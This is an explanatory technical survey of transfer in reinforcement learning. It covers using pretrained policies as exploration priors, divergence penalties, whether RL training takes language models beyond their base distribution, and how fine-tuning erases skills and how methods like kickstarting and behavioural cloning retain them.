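Besides copying a pretrained policy's weights into a new agent, one can keep the policy fixed and let it choose some of the agent's actions, so that the agent finds the new reward sooner. A policy used this way is called an exploration prior. It can help without solving the new task if it reaches useful states more often than random actions do, as the bias towards moving up probably did for the Freeway agents.

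### Why random actions are slow

Suppose an agent starts beside a wall at one end of a corridor, and the reward is n cells away. If the agent steps left or right at random, it keeps undoing its progress and needs about n² steps on average to reach the reward. A policy that keeps moving in the same direction needs n steps. If the reward is 100 cells away, the random agent needs about 10,000 steps on average, while the policy that keeps its direction needs 100.

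An agent can get part of this advantage without any skill by picking a random direction and holding it for m steps. It then needs about (n/m)² such stretches, or n²/m steps in all. With m = 10, the 10,000 steps become 1,000. Experiments that attribute better exploration to an old policy should therefore include a control that simply holds each random direction for several steps. This persistence is less useful to a legged robot, which falls over if it repeats one random movement, so an old policy that can walk is more useful in that case.

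The simplest method is a warm-up. In *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019), a frozen exploration policy acts for 10,000 steps to fill the new agent's empty replay buffer before any updates. In Wołczyk's robot-arm experiments, a warm-up with the old policy accounted for about a quarter of the total transfer. The old policy no longer chooses actions after the warm-up, which is a drawback if the reward is so rare that 10,000 steps don't reach it.

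### Handing over control for a stretch

Behavior Transfer, the method in *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2021), freezes the pretrained policy but keeps it available throughout training, while a separate Q-network learns the target reward. The pretrained policy can take control in two ways.

The first is a "flight", in which the agent follows the old policy for a random number of steps. Each step has a small probability of starting a flight. The probability that a flight lasts n steps is proportional to 1/n², so about 61% of flights last one step, but 6% last at least 10 steps and 0.6% at least 100. Between flights, the agent follows its own Q-values and occasionally acts at random, so it can still try actions the old policy never takes.

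The second is an extra action that means "do what the old policy would do here". The network estimates a value for this action as it does for the joystick actions, and the agent chooses it when that value is highest. Each time the agent does so, the replay buffer stores the step twice, once under the extra action and once under the joystick action it led to. The network therefore also learns the value of that joystick action, and the agent can later choose it without the old policy.

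Flights last more than one step because a single borrowed action rarely takes the agent to a new state. *Leveraging Temporally Extended Behavior Sharing for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about agents that borrow actions from policies for other tasks. Its method repeats the borrowed action for a random length of time, whereas in a flight the old policy chooses each action based on the current observation.

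Campos and colleagues pretrained their policies on Atari games for 16 billion frames with one of two novelty rewards, RND or NGU. NGU combines RND with a second reward for states that are new within the current episode. The new agents all started from random weights and trained on the game's own reward for 5 billion frames. The base algorithm was R2D2, a version of DQN with a memory. One control, εz-greedy, also explores in stretches, but it repeats a single random action throughout each one. The table gives median scores on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100.

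| Exploration | All 57 games | Six games that are hard to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Single random actions | 490 | 32 |
| Repeated random actions | 418 | 104 |
| Old policy, trained with RND | 572 | 145 |
| Old policy, trained with NGU | 539 | 193 |

On the six hard games, repeating random actions produced about 44% of the gain from the NGU policy. The share rises to 72% if each game's score is capped at the human level, so that one very high score can't dominate the average. Campos and colleagues say their version of this control did worse than the original, probably because of different settings. So a large part of the benefit came from persistence, and the rest required a policy that had learned something about the game.

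Each experiment used three seeds, and the scores don't account for the frames used in pretraining. Each pretrained agent trained on 21 billion frames of a game in total, compared with 5 billion for the baselines, and no baseline trained on the game's reward for all 21 billion.

On a different set of 12 games, the full method had a median of 368. Removing either flights or the extra action, the two ways of using the old policy, lowered it to 224, not far above the base agent's 196. The agents chose the extra action most often early in training and less as they improved. Campos and colleagues suggest that the old policy reaches rewards by indirect routes, and the new network gradually finds shorter ones.

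### The same game with other rewards

A policy that seeks novelty already plays many Atari games quite well. The NGU policy had a median score of 82 with no training on the game's reward, so it might have helped only because seeking novelty also earns points in these games. To check, Campos and colleagues changed only the rewards of Ms. Pacman and HERO, which few other Atari experiments have done.

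| Game | What gives points | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | Eating vulnerable ghosts (200 to 1,600) | Eating dots gives 0 | Each dot costs 10 |
| HERO | Rescuing a miner (1,000) | Blowing up walls gives 0 | Each wall costs 300 |

The hard versions are deceptive because an agent must take penalties before it reaches the reward. A HERO player who blows up three walls to save one miner gains only 100 points, and an agent that has never found a miner learns only that blowing up walls loses points.

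The novelty policy often scored very low or below zero on these rewards. Even so, agents that explored with it clearly outscored both agents that explored at random and agents that repeated random actions. One novelty policy per game was enough for all three of that game's reward schemes.

Campos and colleagues also tried starting the new network from the pretrained weights. On the altered games, this often sped up learning but lowered final scores. On the six hard games under their normal rewards, it raised median scores, though less than using the pretrained policy to explore did.

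| Starting weights | Random exploration | Exploration with the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 | 193 |
| Pretrained, with a new head | 109 | 200 |
| All pretrained | 105 | 168 |

When agents could explore with the old policy, its weights added almost nothing, and keeping the old head seemed to do harm. That harm may be limited to games the agents had already mastered, since the three agents in the right-hand column tie at 77 when scores are capped at the human level. The weights helped most where rewards were easy to find. Over all 57 games, most of which give rewards often, pretrained weights with a new head raised the median from 490 to 669 without any help from the old policy. Exploring with the old policy helped most where rewards were hard to find.

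### Adding the old policy's preferences

Another way to use an old policy is to let it influence every action a little. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, do this in their method C-BET. A policy network usually gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. C-BET adds the scores of the old and new networks before this step:

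π(a|s) ∝ exp(f_old(s, a) + f_new(s, a))

The old scores stay fixed and training changes only the new ones. If the old network scores three actions 2, 0 and 0, the agent chooses the first action 79% of the time while the new scores are near zero. If it then learns a new score of 3 for the second action, the probabilities become 26%, 71% and 3%. The new network can override the old one, but it has to learn a larger difference than it would without the old scores.

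The pretraining reward is 1/(N(s′) + N(c)), where N(s′) is how often the agent has visited the new state and N(c) is how often it has seen the same change in its surroundings. Opening a locked door is a rarer change than taking a step, so it gets a larger reward. Parisi and colleagues reset the counts at random moments, because otherwise the counts would grow until every reward was near zero and any policy was as good as any other. If the counts were reset at the start of every episode instead, the agent would forget what it had already explored. It could then keep repeating a loop that looks new for the first few steps of each episode, and never visit a dead end it hasn't explored.

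In the C-BET experiments, agents pretrained on three small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, then learned tasks in ten grid worlds, seven of them new. The layouts changed along with the reward, so the experiments test broader transfer than a change of reward alone. C-BET agents started with nearly optimal policies in most of the ten worlds, and only C-BET solved the hardest of the mazes where keys may be hidden inside boxes.

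The other pretraining rewards show how a prior can cause negative transfer. In all but the two easiest environments, agents pretrained on RND, curiosity or a related reward called RIDE did worse than agents that had no pretraining and added the same intrinsic reward to the task's. Parisi and colleagues explain that these rewards depend on prediction errors, which vanish quickly in such simple environments, so the pretrained policies had little time to learn to explore. They interacted with objects hardly more than a random policy did. The new agents then had to learn despite a fixed bias that carried almost no information.

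In the largest environment, a chain of up to 12 rooms, every method failed. C-BET's old policy had sometimes reached the goal there on its own, but the random scores from the new, untrained network disturbed it enough to prevent learning. In a long task, even a small disturbance at every step can stop a good policy from finishing, which is a reason to let the old policy act alone for many steps at a time.

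Adding scores before a softmax is the same as multiplying probabilities. In *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023) use this product directly and call it policy intersection, because an action is likely only if it is likely enough under both policies. Continuous actions can't be listed and their probabilities multiplied one by one, so they sample many actions from the new policy and pick one with probability proportional to its density under the old policy. Their agent, which controls three air compressors that fill a tank, learned faster this way than by loading an old controller, especially when it had several old controllers to draw on. The experiment varied the machines and kept the goal the same.

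### Penalizing divergence from the old policy

A third method builds the old policy into the objective. The agent maximizes the value of its actions minus a penalty, α times the divergence D(π‖π₀) of its policy π from the old policy π₀. If the values Q are known, the best policy in each state is

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

This is again a product, with Q/α in place of the new network's scores. If π₀ gives every action the same probability, the result is soft actor-critic's target policy, so soft actor-critic in effect uses a uniform prior.

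Suppose the new task needs an action that the old policy took with probability 0.01, and this action has a value 1 higher than each of the others. The new policy multiplies the odds of this action by e^(1/α). With α = 0.2, the new odds are (0.01/0.99) × 148 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.60. With α = 1, they are (0.01/0.99) × 2.72 = 0.027, which gives a probability of 0.03. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

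| Old probability of the needed action | New probability, α = 0.2 | New probability, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An action with a prior probability of 0.01 gets half of the probability once its advantage reaches α × ln 99, or about 4.6α. With α fixed, the prior therefore has less influence when rewards are larger. Copying α from one task to another may change the prior's influence considerably.

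The formula also assumes that the agent already knows the action's value. Before it has tried the action, it has only the prior to guide it. If the task requires a sequence of three such actions, an agent that follows the prior tries the right sequence once in a million attempts, compared with once in 64 for an agent that chooses at random among four actions. A strong prior can therefore slow the search for a new behaviour and then suppress that behaviour after the agent has found it.

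How specific a prior is to one goal depends partly on the information it receives during training, and hiding the goal is one way to make it less specific. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that has to visit several targets in turn, with a prior that isn't told which target comes next. The prior therefore learns to move between targets in general, whereas an untrained policy just jitters. A version with memory also learns the typical order of the visits. This helps more while the order holds, but would presumably hinder an agent whose new reward required a different order.

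### Fine-tune the explorer, or only follow it?

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the two uses of a pretrained policy in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The paper's method, ELLM, rewards a DQN-type agent for achieving goals, such as chopping a tree, that a language model suggests after reading a description of the scene. After pretraining, ELLM agents unlocked about six different achievements per episode, while agents pretrained with RND or APT unlocked fewer than three.

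The agents then had to learn seven tasks, including attacking a cow, making a wooden sword and chopping down four trees in a row. The game stayed the same and only the reward changed. Du and colleagues tried two approaches:

- They fine-tuned the pretrained network on the new reward.
- They trained a new network from random weights, and let the frozen old policy choose half of the actions that the agent would otherwise have taken at random.

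Fine-tuning did poorly for every pretraining method, even one with hand-coded rewards for sensible goals. Early in fine-tuning, the agents often unlearned useful behaviour such as walking around and interacting with objects. Guiding a new agent with the pretrained policy was more reliable. With that approach, ELLM was the only pretraining method whose agents had some success on all seven tasks, though results varied a lot between tasks and seeds.

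The guided agents used the old policy very little. Once random exploration had fallen to its minimum of 1% of actions, the old policy chose only about one action in 200. Single actions from the old policy may be enough to help in Crafter because each action is a whole command, such as "chop tree", and most of the 260 possible commands make no sense. An old policy that favours sensible commands is far better than choosing at random. In a game controlled by small joystick movements, the same schedule would probably help much less.

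This comparison is good evidence of an optimization difficulty, because the old policy, the environment and the new reward were the same in both cases, and the behaviour that fine-tuning lost was still useful when the policy was frozen. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch in the frequency and size of the two rewards, which Liu and Abbeel also suspected was behind APT's weaker Atari results. Lower learning rates, frozen early layers and rescaled rewards reduced the problem, but the agents still learned more slowly or ended up worse than agents trained from scratch. Because the new network started from random weights, the comparison is evidence only about the old policy's behaviour and doesn't show that its weights were reusable.

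Results from a second environment, Housekeep, support this explanation. In Housekeep, a simulated robot tidies misplaced objects in a room. ELLM's pretraining reward was close to the final one there, because a language model's judgments about where things belong mostly match those of the people who defined the task. Fine-tuning and guided exploration both worked for ELLM, with only small dips in performance when fine-tuning began. Agents pretrained with RND or APT, whose rewards have less to do with tidying, did better as guides than when fine-tuned.

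Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference*, also want to stop fine-tuning from erasing exploratory behaviour, but they still fine-tune the policy. At every step, their agent looks up similar situations in its past experience and receives what happened next as an extra input. With RND pretraining, it reached 86% of expert performance on the robots of the URLB benchmark, averaged over the middle half of the scores. Only the reward changes between pretraining and fine-tuning in this benchmark. But the agent also uses its look-ups during pretraining, so some of the improvement may come from better pretraining.

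### Choosing among fifty policies

A single policy that explores everywhere spends little time in any one place. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains up to 50 policies that divide the exploration among them. The policies share their lower layers and have separate heads. As in APT, the reward depends on the distances between visited states, but the states are pooled across all the policies, so each policy gets more reward for going where the others don't.

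When a task arrives, the method runs every pretrained policy on it several times, picks the one with the highest success rate and fine-tunes it with PPO. The tests used a four-legged robot in four settings: open ground, a maze, stepped pyramids and uneven caves. The new reward was 1 for getting close to a goal and 0 otherwise, while the robot and terrain stayed the same.

The chosen policy learned faster than a single policy pretrained to explore everywhere, because it already visited places near the goal. Both did much better within the training budget than a random start, since an untrained robot has to learn to walk before it can find anything. By the end of training, the chosen policy had lost its advantage over the single explorer. De Paola and colleagues suggest that the chosen policy had become more deterministic, while the single explorer kept producing varied experience.

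The average divergence between the places the policies visited rose from 0.60 with 10 policies to 1.02 with 50 in the maze, and from 0.88 to 1.04 in the caves. However, 50 policies have to share the training data, so on open ground they took longer to cover the area than one policy did. The selection step also needs at least one policy that sometimes reaches the goal. If all 50 have a success rate of zero, the choice is arbitrary. Selection added little to ClonEx-SAC, but it may matter more for K-Myriad because its policies are meant to differ, so most of them will be wrong for any given goal.

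A policy that scores well under the new reward isn't always the best one to explore with. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.99. A policy that always takes the second is almost optimal, but an agent that follows it never tries the first. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), which studies the training of language models on human preferences, shows that this changes under a divergence penalty. A high score then implies that a policy also tries what the best policy does, so old policies can be chosen by their score. In the example, if the reference policy takes both actions equally often and α is 1, the policy that always takes the second action scores only 0.30 after the penalty, against 0.995 for the best policy.

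### When the old policy gets in the way

The clearest danger is that the prior rules out an action the new task needs. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) makes a large set of actions manageable by exploring only those whose probability under the prior exceeds a threshold. Exploration will therefore never try an action that was never optimal before, even if the new task needs it. Occasionally taking a completely random action would solve this in principle, but it lowered the success rate in the paper's experiments, presumably because the tasks were similar enough that the excluded actions were nearly always useless.

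A prior can also leave places unexplored even if it excludes no action. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses a model that can produce a policy for any reward built from nine features, and explores a 9-by-9 grid by choosing among these policies. It explores the features efficiently but never reaches some cells. The features barely distinguish those cells from their neighbours, so the method gains little by visiting them and could miss a reward placed in one.

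The old route may also lie on the wrong side of an obstacle. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* (2021) examines tasks in which the old reward favours passing an obstacle on one side and the new reward favours the other. Fine-tuning changes the weights gradually, so the path also shifts gradually and runs into the obstacle somewhere between the two routes. The paper proposes relaxing this barrier at first and then restoring it in stages. A varied set of policies could also help, because one of them may already pass on the other side. In a small maze, two K-Myriad policies learned to reach the same goal from opposite directions.

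Most methods limit the damage by reducing the prior's influence over time. *ExTra* (2019) bases its exploration probabilities on a solved task and makes them more equal as the agent gains experience. By then, a good transfer has already led the agent to the right actions, and the bias from a bad one fades. Parisi and colleagues suggest a similar decay for C-BET when the old policy conflicts with the new goal, for example because something that attracted a curious agent is dangerous. Timing also matters, since a long warm-up with the old policy brought no benefit in Wołczyk's experiments. Behavior Transfer needs no schedule for its extra action, because the agent stops choosing it once other actions have higher values.

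### Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond their prior?

A large language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text, pretrained to predict human writing. Developers often then train it with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. At the start of this training, the model has to find correct solutions by sampling from itself, so the pretrained policy serves as the exploration prior. In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether such training teaches the model new solutions or mostly raises the probability of solutions it could already sample.

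The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Here is a made-up example with two problems.

| Model | p, first problem | p, second problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
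| After reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The trained model does much better with one attempt but much worse with 256, because it has concentrated on one kind of solution and lost another.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. Most of the trained models' solutions already had high probability under the base models. Training on the outputs of a stronger model did add new abilities.

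Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) question the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, since a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained models they examined outperformed the original models on competition mathematics, even with many attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues question the length of training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some tasks where it was already strong, results with many attempts got worse, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

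*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that trained models gained some correct solutions that had been too rare to appear in the base model's samples, but usually lost more. Its theoretical argument is that an action with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, as in the last row of the earlier table. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit on exploration depends on how many samples training can draw and how strongly it keeps the model close to its prior.

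ProRL penalizes divergence from a reference model, but loosens this constraint by replacing the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training. By the formula, one round with α = 1 raises the action's probability from its prior of 0.01 to only 0.03. If each round reaches its optimum and the resulting model becomes the next reference, the action's odds grow by a factor of e each round. After five rounds its probability is 0.60, the same as after a single round with α = 0.2. The action still has to be sampled during the first round, when its probability is lowest.

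## How fine-tuning erases skills the agent already had

In Crafter, agents that Du and colleagues fine-tuned on a new reward often stopped walking around and handling objects, although the new tasks needed both. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) explains how an agent can lose the behaviour that its new task rewards.

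"Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem" divides the states of the new task into two groups. The agent reaches "close" states soon after an episode starts, and it can reach "far" states only by getting through the close ones. In a game, for example, the first level might be close and the later levels far. Early in fine-tuning, nearly all of the agent's experience comes from close states, so its updates improve its behaviour there. Those updates also change its behaviour in far states, because the same weights control both, and the agent has almost no data from far states to correct the changes. By the time it reaches them, it may have lost the skill it had there. Supervised learning on a fixed dataset mostly avoids this problem because every batch is sampled from the whole dataset.

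Wołczyk and colleagues describe two common cases:

- In a state coverage gap, the pretrained agent performs well in far states but doesn't know what to do in close ones. For example, a robot arm can pick up and place objects, but the new task puts the object in a closed drawer. While learning to open the drawer, the arm forgets how to pick things up.
- In an imperfect cloning gap, the pretrained agent is a slightly faulty copy of a good one. Small errors accumulate, so it rarely reaches the far states. If it has a 95% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, it completes all of them only 8% of the time. A slight change of reward between pretraining and fine-tuning can have the same effect.

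### A task with two states

The paper's smallest example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and a policy with one parameter, θ. In s₀ the agent moves to s₁ with probability θ, and in s₁ it stays there with probability f, which also depends on θ. Both of these give a reward of 1. Staying in s₀ gives r₀ and leaving s₁ gives r₁. With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn a return above 10, and the value of starting in s₀ is

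v₀ = 10 × [θ + r₀(1 − θ)(1 − γf) + γθr₁(1 − f)] / (1 − γf + γθ)

In the state coverage gap case, r₀ = 0, r₁ = −1 and f = 2|θ − 0.5|. Pretraining covered only s₁ and left θ at 0, so the agent always stays in s₁ once there. The new task starts in s₀, which an agent with θ = 0 never leaves. Fine-tuning changes θ in whichever direction increases v₀.

| θ, the chance of moving to s₁ | Chance of staying in s₁ | Value of s₀ |
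|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

Raising θ helps at first, but it also makes the agent worse at staying in s₁. At θ = 0.11 the two effects balance and learning stops. The best policy is at θ = 1, but to reach it the agent would have to pass through policies with values as low as 0.34.

For the imperfect cloning gap, r₀ = 0.99 and r₁ = 0. The function f falls from 1 to 0.95 as θ drops from 1 to 0.975, then slowly climbs back to 1 as θ approaches 0. A perfect copy of the expert would have θ = 1 and a value of 10. A copying error of 0.05 puts the agent at θ = 0.95, where the value is 9.58 and increases as θ falls. Fine-tuning therefore takes θ down to 0.08, and the agent mostly stops moving to s₁. A small copying error can thus make fine-tuning move θ away from the expert's, although the agent's final value of 9.93 is only 0.07 below that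 of a perfect copy.

Wołczyk and colleagues chose these functions to make the two states interfere. In a second example, the interference comes from ordinary training. An agent walks right from its home to an apple, then left to return. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability σ(w × observation + b), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The agent pretrains only on the way back, where it should step left. Only w is multiplied by the observation, so only w can make the agent act differently in the two directions.

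Gradient descent from zero changes w and b in the ratio c to 1, so with a small c the agent relies mostly on b. If c = 0.1 and pretraining lowers the chance of stepping right on the way back to 0.7%, the chance on the way out is also about 0.7%. If the agent then practises only the way out until it steps right there 95% of the time, it will also step right 94% of the time on the way back. With c = 2, the agent would step right 95% of the time on the way out after the same pretraining, so it would have little to unlearn. In the experiments, forgetting was worse with a small c and when the apple was further away.

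### Four ways to retain a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four methods of protecting pretrained behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving the weights:

L_EWC(θ) = Σ Fᵢ(θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)²

where θ* stands for the pretrained weights and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old policy's outputs depend on weight i. Behavioural cloning penalizes changes in what the policy does:

L_BC(θ) = E[D(π*(s) ‖ π_θ(s))], with s drawn from stored pretraining states

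Here π* is the pretrained policy and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). Kickstarting uses the same divergence but measures it elsewhere:

L_KS(θ) = E[D(π*(s) ‖ π_θ(s))], with s drawn from the states the agent is visiting now

The fourth method, episodic memory, reserves a tenth of the replay buffer for 10,000 old steps and never overwrites them. It needs an off-policy algorithm, so it was used only with soft actor-critic. None of the penalties applies to the critic, because the earlier robot-arm experiments had shown no benefit from keeping a critic's outputs close to its old ones.

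### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. The pretrained network learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. Pretraining used no reward, and fine-tuning added the game's score as the reward without changing the game. The pretrained network scored 5,218 but, unlike AutoAscend, rarely left the first level, an example of the imperfect cloning gap.

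| Agent | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning lost almost 90% of the pretrained score and ended slightly below the baseline trained from scratch, while kickstarting doubled the pretrained score. Kickstarting penalizes the agent for departing from its pretrained policy, and this penalty halves roughly every 35,000 updates, so the agent gradually becomes freer to improve on that policy.

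Kickstarting works in NetHack because the pretrained policy already plays sensibly on the first level. Copying it there does little harm and keeps the agent from losing its skill before it reaches deeper levels. But kickstarting can't protect behaviour in places the agent doesn't visit. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this by starting agents from 200 saved games in which AutoAscend had just reached the Sokoban level, a box-pushing puzzle. Solving it gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps later. The kickstarted agent struggled to keep this skill, whereas the cloning agent kept training on examples of it from AutoAscend's stored games.

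Wołczyk and colleagues switched off the bonus for random actions whenever they used a retention method, but apparently kept it for plain fine-tuning. The comparison is therefore flawed, because the bonus may have caused some of the losses under plain fine-tuning.

### Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents were pretrained on the part of the game that begins at the seventh room, then had to play from the first room under the same rules and rewards. During plain fine-tuning, their success rate in the seventh room dropped considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agents started reaching that room, but never returned to its pretrained level. With cloning, the success rate stayed near that level, and the agents learned faster and scored higher than those trained with plain fine-tuning or from scratch. Plain fine-tuning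 still preserved some of what the agents had learned, since they left the first room quickly although they had never seen it. Agents trained from scratch took much longer to escape the first two rooms.

The robot arm must complete four stages in a single episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push another object around a wall. A soft actor-critic agent first trained on the last two stages until it always succeeded. The full task then added the first two stages, with their own objects and rewards, and left the familiar stages unchanged. With cloning, agents completed all four stages 80% of the time. Plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch.

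Each stage had its own output head, so training on the first two stages did not update the heads for the last two. The damage must have come through the hidden layers that all the stages shared. After 100,000 steps, the network still gave high probability to the right actions in some states of the last stage, but its success rate on that stage had fallen to zero. By 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed in all of the stage's states. The agent eventually relearned the stage, but with a different solution.

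Kickstarting failed completely in both of these environments. The old policy had never seen the hammer, so it acted arbitrarily around it. Kickstarting penalized the agent for departing from those arbitrary actions, and it did nothing to protect the skill of unplugging the peg until the agent reached the peg. Cloning protected the agent's skill at the old stages while leaving it free to learn the new ones. As few as 100 stored states were enough to keep performance good, though it dropped more at first.

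Wołczyk and colleagues also varied the number of new stages before the familiar ones. The table shows forward transfer on the last stage.

| New stages first | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

When the familiar stages came first, plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods. In that order, the agent practises its old skills from the start, so the result supports the explanation that fine-tuning erases skills the agent isn't practising.

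The agent also forgot skills when the goal stayed the same. In one test, it had to perform two stages it already knew with a constant added to every observation, and then the same two stages unaltered. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting of the unaltered stages, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting.

### A reusable skill, but no conflicting reward

These results fit the prediction for an optimization difficulty. The pretrained agents could already do the later parts of the task, and changing only the fine-tuning procedure let them use that skill. EWC gives the clearest evidence because it stores no examples of correct actions and only limits changes to the weights. Its forward transfer of 0.62 after four new stages must therefore come from what the pretrained weights already contained.

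Cloning achieved more, but it also keeps training the agent on the right actions for the last two stages. This might also help a network with random weights learn faster, but the robot experiments did not test that. Earlier work on NetHack allows a rough comparison. Agents that started from random weights scored 2,090 with kickstarting and 2,809 with cloning, while the fine-tuned agents scored 10,588 and 7,610, respectively. Other differences between the studies may explain part of that gap.

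In all three environments, the new task still needs the old behaviour, so the experiments show that training can destroy a useful skill but don't test a reward that conflicts with the old one. In the corridor example, moving the reward from the right end to the left reverses the best action in every state, so cloning the old policy would penalize each change the agent needs to make. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can hold an agent back if its old policy is suboptimal, and they leave open how to tell which behaviours the agent should keep.

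Whether keeping old experience helps also seems to depend on what the tasks share. Episodic memory worked well in the four-stage task, where the old steps and their rewards were still part of the new task. But in the earlier experiments on pairs of different robot-arm tasks, keeping the old replay buffer made forward transfer strongly negative.

### Why reinforcement learning makes language models forget less

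In research on language models, "forgetting" usually refers to a different problem, in which a model trained on a new task gets worse at other tasks. It is no longer practising those tasks, and the new task may not require them. The two main ways to train a model on a new task are supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning affect a model's existing skills. They trained a language model of 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning was on-policy, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no penalty for diverging from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal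 performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it substantially.

Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of forgetting under both methods was the KL divergence between the original and new policies, D(π₀‖π), measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of weight change explained at most 58%. In the language models, it explained 71%.

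On-policy learning tends to keep this divergence small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method with probability 0.4, by another with probability 0.1, and otherwise gets it wrong. Keeping only its correct answers gives the two methods probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of this policy from the original is log 2, or about 0.69, and no policy that is always right can have a smaller one. If a teacher's examples show only the second method, supervised fine-tuning pushes that method's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards log 10, or about 2.30.

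Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest perfect policy, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. It also uses the divergence in the opposite direction, D(π‖π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well. Two experiments support the explanation more directly. In the image task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, a method that trained the model only on its own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain why the old skills were protected.

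The agents in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge also learned on-policy, but they still lost skills. They probably differ from language models because a language model's prompts come from the whole training set from the first update onwards, while a game agent sees only the states its own policy reaches and may not reach the later ones for millions of steps. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic, so their results provide little evidence about the robot task.

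### What later studies found

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The table gives their results in percentage points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The loss is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
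|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They agree that on-policy data is the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model trained on answers it had generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data, but answers generated only once, by the initial model, didn't give the same protection. They are less convinced that divergence explains the effect, because its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 across their experiments. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) gives stronger evidence against the divergence explanation, because a model trained by reinforcement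 learning kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised one, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's.

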